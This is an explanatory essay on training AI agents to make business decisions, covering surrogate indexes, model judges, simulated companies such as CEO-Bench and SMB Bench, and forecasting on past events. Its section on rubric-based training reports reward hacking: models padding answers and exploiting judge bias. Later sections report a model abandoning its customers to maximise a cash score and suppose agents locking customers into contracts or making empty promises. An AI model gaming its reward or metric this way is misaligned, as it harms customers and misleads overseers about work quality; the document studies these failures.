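Netflix has tested the surrogate index on many more decisions. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared predictions from 14 days of data with results at day 63. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, but high agreement is easy to get if most changes make no detectable difference. Among the changes that the longer results showed to be worth launching, the index identified only 65% to 79%.

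### Decisions that break the index

Surrogacy fails when a decision affects the outcome in a way the early measures miss. Athey and colleagues give the example of smaller school classes, which may raise adult earnings through social skills that test scores don't capture.

A cut in research spending would be worse, because the index could predict a gain from a decision that loses money. Suppose a software firm's AI cancels a research programme that costs $500,000 a year. First-year profit rises by $500,000, and logins and cancellations hardly change, since customers still have the same product. If each extra dollar of first-year profit has in the past come with $2 of extra profit over three years, the index predicts a gain of $1 million. But the firm saves $1.5 million over three years and loses $2.5 million in sales once competitors offer features it never developed, which leaves it $1 million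 worse off. Training on the index would have reinforced the cut.

The firm could add research spending to the early measures. The value of that spending would then have to be estimated from past records, but firms that spend heavily on research may do well for other reasons, such as being rich enough to afford it.

Such reversals seem to be rare in ordinary product changes. In *Evaluating for the Long Term*, Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) report on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most weren't very worried about effects that change direction over time, and thought publications overstate the problem because reversals are interesting to read about. But they listed pricing as an exception, along with getting players to spend more in games, and content quality. Facebook, for example, turned off its filters against clickbait and similar content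 for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active.

The experts also gave reasons to doubt that an index would work for strategy. An index tends to work only for experiments like those used to build it, and simple early measures do poorly for new products and radical changes. To build an index from experiments alone, a company needs at least as many long experiments as the index has components, and few companies have that many. Permanent changes are also a problem. The *Globe*'s discount ended after eight weeks, but a permanent price rise keeps affecting customers at every renewal, after the early measures have stopped.

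Early business measures are therefore most promising for decisions a firm makes repeatedly, such as setting discounts. A decision to enter a new market has few precedents from which to estimate an index.

### Training on rubrics and other substitutes

AI developers have mostly relied on model judges for open-ended tasks, because a judge can score thousands of attempts without waiting for anyone to act on them. In *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Ling-3.0-Flash, a 124-billion-parameter model, to write interactive web apps. An app with invalid code scored 0, one that would crash scored 0.1, and one that should run scored between 0.2 and 1, depending on how well it met a rubric. The judge also traced each failure to the lines of code that probably caused it. When an app scored below its group's average, training gave those lines up to three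 times the usual weight.

The model's pass rate on MiniAppBench, a benchmark for such apps, rose from 26.85% to 41.25%, and its score on a second benchmark rose from 71.71 to 76.19. Tracing failures to their causes is the part most relevant to a company, but a company's records seldom show which decision lost a customer as clearly as source code shows which lines control a broken button.

Wang and colleagues used a reward that ignores the answer altogether and scores the shape of the model's written reasoning. Their program sorts the reasoning steps into groups by meaning and links two groups whenever a step from one directly follows a step from the other. The reward is

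$$\frac{C}{2}+\frac{1}{1+L}$$

where C measures how densely neighbouring groups are linked and L is the average number of links between any two groups. On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 64.5 to 72.2. Training on the correct answers raised it to 71.7. After training on open-ended prompts, the model's scores on WildBench, which relies on a model judge, rose by 30–35%.

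That is a surprisingly good result for a reward that doesn't measure correctness, but I would be cautious about using it for business decisions. The formula gives full marks to a trace with three groups of steps if each group is linked to the other two, whatever the steps contain. A well-organised argument for a price rise could therefore score well even if it is wrong about the customers.

Developers can also combine kinds of reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a study in which using exact checks for closed problems and rubrics for open questions worked better than using either alone.

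The mathematics scores come from checking against known answers. The gains on open-ended tasks are all in scores from benchmarks or judges, so they don't show that anyone found the apps useful. The surrogate index has been compared with real employment and revenue, which is a harder test, though on much narrower decisions.

### When the score rises and quality falls

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model judge's score as the sum of three parts:

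$$J=r_{\text{true}}+B+\epsilon$$

Here r_true is the real quality of the work, B is the judge's bias (for example, towards long or flattering answers) and ε is random noise. More attempts average out the noise, as they do with luck in business, but not the bias, because the judge makes the same mistake every time. Training then reinforces whatever takes advantage of that mistake.

Choosing the highest-scoring of many attempts is enough to make the results look better than they are. If true quality and the judge's error vary independently among attempts, each with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best-scoring of 100 attempts will score about 3.5 points above average but be only about 1.8 points better. Quality still rises in this case, but it falls when the easiest way to raise the score also makes the work worse, such as padding a plan to satisfy more criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) reports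 that earlier research found such a fall with learned reward models. Past a certain point, further training lowered the score from a more reliable reward model.

Two experiments from Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, measured the same effect with rubrics. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. They used either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and compared both with a panel of three leading models. At each stage they asked what share of the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met were ones that the whole panel rejected:

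| Training judge | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In about a third of the cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, the criterion required two things and the answer supplied only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the answer only implied, or accepted something on roughly the right topic. An AI could exploit the pricing rubric in the same ways. If the rubric asked it to estimate customer losses and check the estimate against earlier price rises, the AI might learn to write down an estimate without checking it.

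In the second experiment, Yang, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had a stronger model regrade its answers to medical questions outside the training set. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak. If the stronger judge were merely too strict throughout, its scores would not have risen and then fallen.

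To keep any single trick from earning a reward every time, the researchers left out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step. This raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 7 points on science questions. But even in the best of these science runs, the score fell about 16 points from its peak.

A better judge doesn't make up for a bad rubric. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, even when the stronger judge had supervised training, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original model. The trained model's answers covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the criteria rewarded including something, and few penalised false or useless additions.

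Early business measures can go wrong in the same way. One expert at the workshop described a team that learns that users' activity after seven days predicts their activity after sixty, and then sends them a notification every seven days. Seven-day activity goes up, but it no longer predicts sixty-day activity. Similarly, an AI rewarded for few cancellations in the first quarter could move customers to contracts they can't cancel.

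A developer can stop training before quality starts to fall if she has an independent measure of quality. Yang, Guo and colleagues had such a measure in their stronger judge. A firm that trains on a pricing rubric may not find out when quality peaked until it sees how many customers renew.

### Is judging easier than doing?

The usual reply is that judging work is easier than doing it, so judges should improve along with the models they train. Will Brown of Prime Intellect, which sells training tools, makes a version of this argument in his talk *Reinforcement Learning without Verifiable Rewards* (2026). He says that it is easier to see in hindsight where an attempt went wrong, that a developer can check whether several models agree, and that judges often detect the tricks a person would notice.

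Mahmoud and colleagues' results partly support him. On medical prompts, agreement with their panel ranged from 62% for the worst judge to 93% for GPT-5, and the stronger training judge wrongly gave credit about a seventh as often as the weak one. Larger models didn't exploit the weak judge noticeably more than small ones. Cost is also less of an obstacle for business decisions. Yang, Guo and colleagues trained with a cheap judge because the better one cost 20 times as much, but a few dollars to judge a plan is trivial compared with the cost of running a company.

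The case for scoring decisions early is strongest for mistakes that are visible in the record. A judge with access to the accounts could have flagged at once that Claudius was selling metal cubes below cost. Many failures in the live trials were of this kind, so training with model judges could probably teach an AI to avoid them without a long wait.

The argument that judging is easier than producing the work is much weaker for a price rise than for a proof. A proof contains everything needed to check it, but a pricing plan doesn't contain the customers' reactions. A judge that reads the plan in advance has to forecast how many customers will leave, which is the same problem the AI faced when it wrote the plan. A better model would presumably forecast better in either role, but judging would still not be easier than planning. Agreement among several judges helps less than it seems to, because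 they may have learned the same mistaken beliefs about customers from the same books.

Checking a judge against real results would take far fewer companies than comparing two similar policies. Suppose 15% of the companies whose plans the judge rates above average succeed, compared with 7% of the rest. By the earlier formula, about 470 companies would be enough to detect the difference. An investor with 500 companies could learn after three years whether the judge's ratings predicted success. She would need to repeat the check later, because further training against the judge could teach the AI to write plans that the judge overrates.

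## Training and testing in simulated companies

A simulated company calculates how customers will react to a pricing plan, whereas a judge that reads the plan has to guess. The simulation uses rules that programmers wrote, and it calculates the next month's sales from the customers' reaction. An AI can therefore see the later effects of a decision within hours of making it.

In *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), AI models ran a simulated software company for 500 days. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 11 turns, or steps of reading and acting, per simulated week. If a turn takes 20 seconds, the 500 days pass in a little over four hours. The model's best run cost $213 in usage fees. Telling a 12% success rate from a 10% one requires 7,680 runs, which would cost about $1.6 million at that price. The same number of real companies would need about $13.8 billion before any of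 it was recovered. A simulated bankruptcy also harms no employees or suppliers, so nobody has to approve risky decisions in advance.

Four hours is still much longer than it takes to check a mathematics answer. If each of the 10,400 steps in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had to wait for a full simulated run of 500 days, training would take about five years. That is much less than 31,200 years, but developers would still want shorter trials or fewer steps.

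A simulator also allows replay. The developer can save the company's exact state on some morning, let the AI raise the price, then go back to the same morning and let it keep the old price. This shows what would have happened otherwise, and it removes much of the luck from the comparison. If A and B are the profits after the two decisions, each with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between them, then

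$$\operatorname{Var}(A-B)=2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

Suppose the standard deviation of outcomes, σ, is $5,000 and the better decision is worth $1,000 more. If the two decisions are tested in unrelated simulated histories, the correlation between their outcomes, ρ, is zero, and the developer needs about 390 runs of each decision to detect the difference. If both decisions face the same recession and supplier failures, ρ might be 0.9, and about 40 pairs of runs are enough.

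This works only if the chance events stay the same. If a simulator drew all of them from one sequence of random numbers, one extra request for market research would use up a number and change every later event. Chen and colleagues therefore gave different parts of their simulator separate sequences.

### 500 days at a fictional software company

In CEO-Bench, the AI runs NovaMind, a simulated company that sells software subscriptions. The company starts with $1 million and no customers, and the AI's score is the cash the company holds on day 500. If cash falls below zero, the run ends in bankruptcy. The AI has 34 tools for tasks such as setting prices, buying advertisements, funding research and negotiating with large customers. It uses them by writing programs, and can search a 19-table database for orders, payments and complaints. At the start of each simulated week, the software clears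 the AI's history, leaving it only its instructions and a file of its own notes.

The market has 26 groups of customers, and each customer within a group has private preferences. An ordinary customer accepts a price C only if it fits the budget and the quality they perceive satisfies

$$Q_{\text{perceived}}\ \ge\ q_{\min}+(q_{\max}-q_{\min})\,\psi(C)$$

where ψ rises with the price, between 0 and 1. For example, a customer with a minimum of 20 and a maximum of 80 requires a quality of 50 at a price where ψ is 0.5. The AI never sees these numbers or the customers' satisfaction. It has to infer them from cancellations, support requests and simulated social media.

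Many of the AI's decisions have delayed effects. If it halves spending on customer support, cash rises the same day, but unresolved complaints then lower perceived quality, some customers cancel on their next billing date, and the company's reputation suffers, which brings in fewer new customers. A simulated competitor also responds to the AI's improvements by raising customers' expectations by 20% to 50% of the total improvement so far. Removing the competitor made the task much easier.

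The published results changed a great deal within weeks. In the paper's first version, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 finished with $27.8 million and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with $21.3 million in their best runs. Both beat a simple program without AI, which made $15.8 million. The benchmark's web page, *CEO-Bench* (2026), added Claude Fable 5 and noted that it was the only model to finish above $1 million more than once. In the July version, Fable 5 led with $12.6 million, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.3 million and Opus 4.8 with $2.4 million. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital* reports that the simple program beats nearly all the models. It beats all of them in the July results.

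Opus 4.8's best result fell by 91% between versions. Either chance or a change in the set-up could explain the drop. Three runs per model are too few to tell, especially when the headline figure is the best of the three. In the June results, GPT-5.5 made $21.3 million in one run and went bankrupt in the other two. All three runs also used the same random seed, so they show how much a model's results vary in one market but very little about how it would do in another. The results listed under a model's name also may not come entirely from that model. According to the web page, one Fable 5 run stopped because the model refused to continue, and some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8.

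The comparison also favours the simple program, which keeps prices fixed, concentrates advertising and product development on a few customer groups, and buys computing capacity according to recent use. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program and reported the best one, whereas each model had to run NovaMind without practice. The program's lead is encouraging for training in simulators, since it suggests that even a crude policy can gain a lot from repeated attempts, but those settings may suit only NovaMind.

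In both versions, Opus 4.8 won many customers early and then lost them all about halfway through. In the June version, it had decided to cut expenses and keep the cash, and it got the top score among the models despite having no customers. A real owner would want a company that was still worth something after day 500.

Length alone doesn't explain the models' difficulties. When Chen and colleagues shortened the simulation to 50 days in the first version, only GPT-5.5 made a profit, although 50 days may also be too short for good investments to pay off. Many models also made simpler mistakes. With five advertising channels to choose from, most put less than 20% of a customer group's advertising money into its best channel, a smaller share than random choice would give on average.

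A hand-written strategy also beat AI models in a simulated trading business. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models $80,000 each to buy goods from suppliers and sell them abroad, using product and supplier data from the trading site Alibaba.com. Each model had ten runs. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with an average final worth of $188,488. The weakest model averaged $20,856, and 51% of all runs lost money. The hand-written strategy, designed by experts, reached $436,195 using only information available to the models.

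### Training on late consequences

CEO-Bench and Business Arena measure what existing models can do. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes) also uses a simulator to train a model. Its SMB Bench, published in November 2026, puts a model in charge of buying fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler over a 90-day quarter. The wholesaler sells to passing shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants.

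Running short of stock can reduce later sales in two ways. If the broccoli sells out by noon, the records show only what was sold, and a buyer who orders the same amount again will keep losing sales that nobody has counted. If a restaurant receives less than it ordered, it may order less in later weeks. In the simulator, three weeks of deliveries 10% short cut an account's volume by two-thirds. The buyer can prevent this by switching on "shortfall cover", which buys the missing goods locally at 6 a.m. for about two and a half times the wholesale price. But this uses cash that the firm needs for its next wholesale order.

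SMB Bench has six businesses, each with three versions of the quarter. In the normal version, accounts don't react to short deliveries. In the customer-loss version they do, and in the supplier-shock version the cheapest supplier also becomes unreliable from day 21. All three look identical to the buyer on the first morning. The score is

$$\text{Profit}=R-C_{\text{goods}}-C_{\text{waste}}-C_{\text{short}}-C_{\text{ops}}-C_{\text{lost}}$$

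where R is revenue and the costs are goods sold, spoiled stock, compensation for short deliveries, operations and lost customers. The last cost charges the buyer for 28 days of reduced demand at 30% of the price. It is there so that the AI can't gain by neglecting customers just before the quarter ends, which is the kind of gap that CEO-Bench's cash score leaves open.

Bansal and colleagues first tested 16 leading models in 859 runs. A fixed buying rule that did not adjust to changing conditions and used no notes earned an average of $6,412 a quarter. Only three models earned more. GPT-6 Astra averaged $7,749, which was $46 more than Gemini 4 Carbon, and Claude Fable 5.2 came third with $7,275. A scripted strategy based on wholesalers' usual practices earned $10,795, and a program given information about the future earned $16,923.

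The models often worked out what was wrong without acting on it. In 323 quarters with accounts that reacted, nine of the models connected falling orders to their own short deliveries in 69 cases. They protected all six accounts within three mornings in only 12 cases. Grok 4.7 recorded the connection in 26 runs and never acted in time. Models wrote down a demand forecast in 136 cases, and in 107 of those they stocked less than 60% of what they had forecast. Bansal and colleagues could check that this was a mistake by replaying some of these quarters with the orders that the model's notes had called for, which raised net value by 1.3% to 2.7% of sales.

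Bansal and colleagues chose to train Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model. They used Businesses 1 to 4 for training data and Business 5 for adjusting the instructions and method, and held back Business 6 for one final test. Earlier, they had trained another Qwen model to imitate stronger models, using 65,235 actions from 44 of those models' profitable runs. It became much better at predicting what the stronger models would do next. But in 17 of 24 trials that began on day 60, it broke down before the end of the quarter, often through badly formatted commands, and it never beat the run it had started from.

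The method that worked better used replay:

1. Take a recorded quarter by a stronger model and pick a morning between day 60 and day 85.
2. Replay the quarter up to that morning, then let Qwen continue it to the end four times, with the same chance events each time.
3. Give a continuation a reward of 1 if it finishes properly and earns more than the original run did, and 0 otherwise.
4. Weight the four continuations by comparing their rewards, as in the date-conversion example, but divide by the average reward R̄ instead of the standard deviation.

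$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{\bar R+\epsilon}$$

If only one of the four continuations succeeds, it gets a weight of +3 and the other three get −1 each. If all get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that morning.

In one supplier-shock quarter at Business 2, the original run by Gemini 4 Argon lost $3,632. Qwen continued that run from day 60 four times, losing $2,725, $2,883, $3,725 and $3,737. Training reinforced the first two continuations and discouraged the others. Of those discouraged, one had stopped protecting its customers and the other had run out of cash. Although all four lost money, comparing them with the original run still showed which decisions were better from that starting point.

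Bansal and colleagues also tried using the profit in dollars as the reward, which worked worse. A crashed run scored −$65,000, so one crash made the other continuations look excellent, even when they had earned over $3,000 less than the original run. Over the same four updates, the share of runs that finished properly fell to 69%, compared with 94% under the 1-or-0 reward.

The training was very small, with four updates and 64 continuations in total, and half of the 16 starting points gave no signal. The model then ran Business 6 for 12 quarters and lost an average of $4,495, compared with $5,984 for the untrained model with the same instructions. The difference of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so a 95% interval runs from about −$730 to +$3,710, and the training may not have raised profit. Reliably detecting a gain of that size would take about 55 quarters under each policy. A simulator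 can easily run that many, but more quarters at Business 6 would not show whether the training helps at a seventh business.

Training changed the model's behaviour more clearly than its profit. The model switched off customer protection 5.8 times per quarter before training and once after. Quarters with losses above $10,000 fell from three in 12 to one. But both the untrained and trained models recognised the effects of empty shelves in about 85% of cases, so the training seems to have taught Qwen to keep to a decision rather than to notice more.

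The model also learned only about the last part of the quarter, because every trial started on day 60 or later. In that time, an incomplete delivery can reduce a restaurant's orders, but the model cannot learn whether it chose the right suppliers in the first week. The period is also far shorter than the three years that a company's strategy may need.

### Causes that nobody wrote in

An AI may perform worse in the real world than in a simulator, a loss researchers call the sim-to-real gap. One source of the gap is that a simulator contains only the causes its makers put there. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they reduced NovaMind's product to a quality score because they found no reliable way to judge ideas for changing it. They also left out legal compliance, security and fundraising. No amount of practice at NovaMind would teach an AI whether customers would prefer a different product,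 or that a contract like the one Claudius nearly signed for onions is illegal. Business Arena does fine companies that trade without the required permits, and one model averaged $51,750 in fines per run, but it can penalise only violations that its makers anticipated.

A simulator can also include a cause but get its strength wrong. Bansal and colleagues fitted shoppers' demand to public sales data and consulted wholesalers about how the work is done, but they chose the rule for how quickly restaurants reduce their orders themselves. If real restaurants tolerate short deliveries better than the rule assumes, an AI trained in the simulator will spend too much on preventing them. The normal quarters at Business 6 give an idea of the cost, because accounts there don't react to short deliveries. The trained model still bought emergency stock and lost an average of $3,557 in those quarters, while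 GPT-6 Astra earned $5,218, though the expensive protection was only one of the reasons.

This problem is worst for the decisions where fast feedback would be most valuable. To simulate how a cut in research spending affects sales three years later, a simulator's designers have to know roughly how large the effect is, and that evidence has to come from real companies that waited three years. A simulator can help an AI work out the consequences of facts that people already know, such as how stock, delivery times and cash interact. Those interactions are complicated enough that most leading models lose to a fixed rule, so models can learn a lot from simulators, but much of corporate strategy depends on facts that nobody has measured.

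Simulated people cause a different problem. In Vending-Bench, an earlier simulator in which an AI runs a vending machine, a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier can reward promises that no real supplier would believe. For example, the AI might ask for half price today and promise to order 10,000 cans next month. A real supplier would want a deposit. If the simulated one agrees without a deposit, training will reinforce empty promises, and the AI may make them to real suppliers.

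Chen and colleagues avoided this by using formulas to determine almost everything. Flattery doesn't affect a formula, but neither does a good argument, and much of a chief executive's work is persuading people. Makers of simulators have to choose between simulated people who are too easily convinced and ones who respond to little besides price and quality. A better language model would simulate a more sceptical supplier, so this part of the gap may shrink as models improve.

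During training, an AI will also find the simulator's errors, just as it finds the errors of a model judge. Pan and colleagues tried to rule out such errors by comparing sensible strategies with lazy and manipulative ones. For pricing, a strategy that covered all its costs finished $50,300 ahead of one that charged extreme prices, which finished $58,100 ahead of one that priced near cost. The sensible strategy also won in the tests of product choice, market events, tariffs and customer service. These checks are useful, but they cover only the shortcuts that Pan and colleagues thought of, and an AI that trains on thousands of simulated businesses will try many others.

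A trained model's performance can drop from one business to another even within the same simulator. At Business 5, the trained Qwen model reacted well when its main supplier became unreliable, cutting that supplier's share of orders from 64% to 47%. At Business 6, where the reliable alternatives took two days to deliver instead of one, the model raised the failing supplier's share from 67% to 75%, even though it had noted that the supplier was cancelling 15–20% of orders. It relied on emergency purchases, which cost $11,868 a quarter, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra. Bansal and colleagues think one cause was a rule in the model's instructions, drawn from Businesses 1 to 4, that limited how much stock it could hold. A real wholesaler will probably differ from the simulated businesses in ways that do more damage than an extra day of delivery time.

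There are some signs that the simulators capture real weaknesses. In Business Arena, one model sold below cost in 98 of 142 orders in a single run, as Claudius did with its metal cubes. Claudius's return to discounts also resembles what some models did in SMB Bench, where they wrote down the right diagnosis but kept buying as before. These similarities suggest that a model that fails in a simulator will often fail in a shop too, but they are weaker evidence of whether success in a simulator carries over.

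The scores in CEO-Bench, SMB Bench and Business Arena all come from simulated businesses, so they can't show whether models would rank the same way in real ones. Pan and colleagues found that their ranking of models is repeatable, with a correlation of about 0.9 between the rankings from two halves of their ten runs. But a simulator that is wrong in the same way every time would also give repeatable rankings. A direct test would have ten models each run several similar real shops, and compare their ranking by profit with their ranking in the simulator. With ten models, the correlation would have to be at least about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

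Testing the simulator one piece at a time would be cheaper. Before a real wholesaler changes its prices or delivery promises, the simulator could predict how customers will respond, and the wholesaler could compare the prediction with the following month's orders. A simulator that gets these monthly responses wrong is not worth training in, though one that gets them right could still be wrong about the third year.

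### Habits that might carry over

Supporters of simulators can reply that no single simulator has to be accurate. A developer could generate thousands of simulated companies with different customers, competitors, costs and delays, and train the AI to do well on average across all of them. Customers would leave after a small price rise in some companies and hardly notice it in others, so an AI that memorised the best price for NovaMind would do badly in most of them. To do well, it would have to learn general habits, such as trying a price on a few customers first and keeping enough cash to survive a mistake. It could then apply these habits to a real company as it would to any unfamiliar simulated one.

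Gemini 4 Argon showed this habit in one run of SMB Bench. On day 2, it protected two of its six accounts against short deliveries. On day 10, it compared them with the other four, whose orders had fallen by 40–50% while the protected accounts were ordering as much as before. It protected the other four that morning. The same method would work equally well at a wholesaler whose customers behaved quite differently, because the AI measured their behaviour instead of assuming it. The test took just over a week, although the full cost of losing those customers would have built up over months.

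The Qwen results offer limited support for the reply. The model trained on four businesses and kept its commitments more consistently in a sixth it had never seen. But all six are produce wholesalers in the same simulator and follow the same basic rules. The simulator would still lack fundraising and lawsuits after a thousand variations in customers' price sensitivity, and an AI might learn habits that work in every simulated company because all of them leave out the same things.

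A general habit can also be too broad to suit a particular company. In the first version of CEO-Bench, Claude Opus 4.7 repeatedly cut spending in response to setbacks. It avoided bankruptcy in all three runs, but its best run ended with $389,959, less than 40% of what it started with. In Business Arena, Qwen 3.7 Max used only 22% of its starting capital and missed most of its opportunities. GPT-5.5 spent too much in one Business Arena run, and by day 19 it had no cash and about $90,000 tied up in stock. It recovered by selling off slow products and pausing its advertising. Models that spend too little and models that spend too much would both benefit from knowing how much cash to keep, but the right amount depends on the company.

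Even if the habits an AI learns in simulators aren't enough to run a company well, they could make real trials much more productive. If the AI learned to avoid selling below cost, running out of cash and forgetting its own decisions, its chance of success might rise from one in a thousand to one in fifty. It would then need an average of 50 real companies to get its first success, instead of 1,000. The developer would spend fewer slow, expensive trials on mistakes that a simulator can already reproduce.

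## Learning from decisions whose results are already known

Firms' own records may contain facts that simulators lack. For example, many firms have cut their research spending, and some of the results are already known. A developer can show a model only what people knew on the day of one of these decisions, ask it to predict or decide, and immediately score the answer using what happened next, without waiting years for the result.

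### Forecasts of events that have already happened

In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model to forecast in this way. They collected dated news articles and chose a cutoff date for each example. An automated system then wrote a yes-or-no question about politics, economics or business, using only articles from before that date. The answers came days or weeks after the cutoff. A separate language model looked for each answer in later articles, and the researchers discarded questions it couldn't settle confidently. They trained on 5,120 questions with cutoffs between July 2024 and January 2025, and kept 500 later ones for testing.

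The model in training, Qwen3-32B, saw only the earlier articles. It reasoned in writing and ended with a probability p that the event would happen. Its reward was

$$r=y\ln p+(1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose the question is whether a merger will close by the end of March. A forecast of 80% earns −0.22 if the merger closes and −1.61 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 99% earns −0.01 or −4.61. If the true chance is 80%, the first forecast averages −0.50 and the second −0.93, so exaggerating doesn't pay. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honest probabilities a proper scoring rule.

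The model made four forecasts for each question, and training reinforced the ones that scored above the average of the four. At 32 questions per step, one pass through the data took 160 steps. If each step had required a three-week wait for the answers, training would have taken about nine years.

The researchers tested the model on their own later questions and on 293 questions that people had written for the forecasting site Metaculus. The table gives Brier scores, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

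| | Metaculus | Researchers' own questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.243 |
| Qwen3-32B after training | 0.179 | 0.198 |
| Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, untrained | 0.211 | 0.226 |

The model improved by 27% on Metaculus questions and 19% on the researchers' own. Before training, it was hardly better than always answering 50%, and slightly worse by the logarithmic score. Part of the gain probably came from the model becoming less overconfident, which is useful but doesn't show that it learned more about mergers.

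Later work also trains the model to look for evidence. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, had a model search an archive of dated news and forecast each event on several dates before it was over. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks, about four per event. On one test, the share of events for which the model's favoured outcome was right rose from 41.6% to 50.5%. However, four forecasts of one event are all affected by the same luck, so the model learns less from them than from forecasts of four separate events. Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, trained a smaller model on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Its search attempts fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per question, while its probabilities became 30–40% better calibrated.

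Ye and colleagues show that when outcomes depend partly on luck, the usual algorithm can distort a model's probabilities because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When forecasts cluster around 80%, the Brier score varies about four times as much if the event fails to happen as if it happens. The division therefore cuts the weight of each failure, relative to each success, to a quarter of what it should be. By their formula, training would push a correct forecast of 80% towards about 94%. They subtract the average but skip the division, as Turtel and colleagues did. Training on companies' results with the standard method could likewise make an AI chief executive overconfident.

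### Hiding the outcome from the model

This kind of training is only useful if the model doesn't already know what happened. Removing later articles from the material it is given isn't enough, because it may have learned the outcome in pre-training. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that this can happen even if the model has never seen the question, because text written after the forecast date reflects the events that determined the outcome. For example, a model that has read about the pandemic will advise a restaurant chain against expanding in December 2019, even if it has read nothing about that chain.

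To keep the results out of a model's training text, developers usually choose events that ended after that text did. Turtel and colleagues did this, and Ye and colleagues used only forecast dates after their model's public release. This is easy when results arrive within weeks, but with company strategy it brings back much of the wait. A strategy chosen in January 2024 has its three-year result in January 2027. Training text that ends in mid-2026 can't include that result, but it may cover the first two and a half years. To exclude all of it, the developer needs a model trained on nothing written after January 2024, which means using an old model or paying to pre-train a new one on old text. Private records from small firms are safer because their results probably never appeared in public text, though the training text would still cover any recession in those years.

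Another approach is to train the model not to use information from after the decision. *TEMPO* (2026) checks the date of each piece of evidence in a group of answers, and rewards good performance only if none of the answers relies on later evidence. If 10% of answers do, only 43% of groups of eight can earn that reward, so training strongly discourages using later evidence. The check works for evidence that the model cites, but it can't detect when later material in the training data influenced an answer without being cited.

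Leaks also occur in summaries of the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) scores forecasts against the market price at the time instead of the eventual outcome. This removes the wait and much of the luck, but the model also learns the market's mistakes, and most of a firm's decisions have no market price to train on. An audit of the paper's 1,024 summaries found eight that contained the price or a figure close to it, few enough to make little difference to the results.

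### Why a decision is harder to score

A developer can use one outcome to score any number of forecasts. If a model gives four probabilities that a merger will close, she can score all four once the outcome is known, because none of them affected the merger. But if the model proposes four prices for bookkeeping software and the firm charged $260, the records show what happened at $260 but not what would have happened at the other three prices. The developer also can't return to the same starting point and try again, as she could in a simulator.

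Comparing firms that charged different prices is misleading if they had different reasons for doing so. *Trajectory Inspection* (2020), which examines the use of hospital records to train AI to treat sepsis, notes that the usual evaluation methods have sometimes rated a policy of giving no drugs highly compared with what doctors do. A likely reason is that doctors give more drugs to sicker patients, who are more likely to die anyway. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, reproduces the error in a simulated programme in which counsellors make more visits to families who need more help. A simple regression on the number of visits made them look harmful and led to a policy of no visits, although visiting every family would have been much better. Similarly, firms often cut prices because sales are falling, so an AI could wrongly learn from their records that price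 cuts drive customers away.

Forecasting can still help with decisions, since a model that judges pricing plans could become more accurate by training on past outcomes. But the developer can check its predictions only for prices that firms actually charged.

### Reweighting the records

Researchers estimate how well a new policy would have done from records of an old one by a method called off-policy evaluation. Its basic form gives more weight to records in which the old policy did what the new one would do. The weight of a record with T decisions is

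$$w=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\mu(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

where μ is the old policy's probability of taking the recorded decision and π is the new policy's. The estimate is the average of each record's result multiplied by its weight.

Suppose the bookkeeping firm raised the price for a random 20% of customers, and a new policy would raise it for 60%. Customers who got the increase count three times as much (60/20), and the others count half as much (40/80). If the first group brought in an average of $500 and the second $450, the estimate for the new policy is 0.2 × 3 × 500 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 450, or $480 per customer. The estimate is correct if the old policy sometimes made each choice the new one would make, and if the records include everything that influenced both the choice and the result.

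The method works well for one decision but fails over long sequences. If the new policy agrees with the recorded choice 90% of the time, independently at each step, it will match all 100 decisions in only about one of every 38,000 records. A developer with the records of 3,840 companies would have about a 10% chance of finding a full match. If she found only one, her estimate would depend entirely on that company's result, including any effect of luck.

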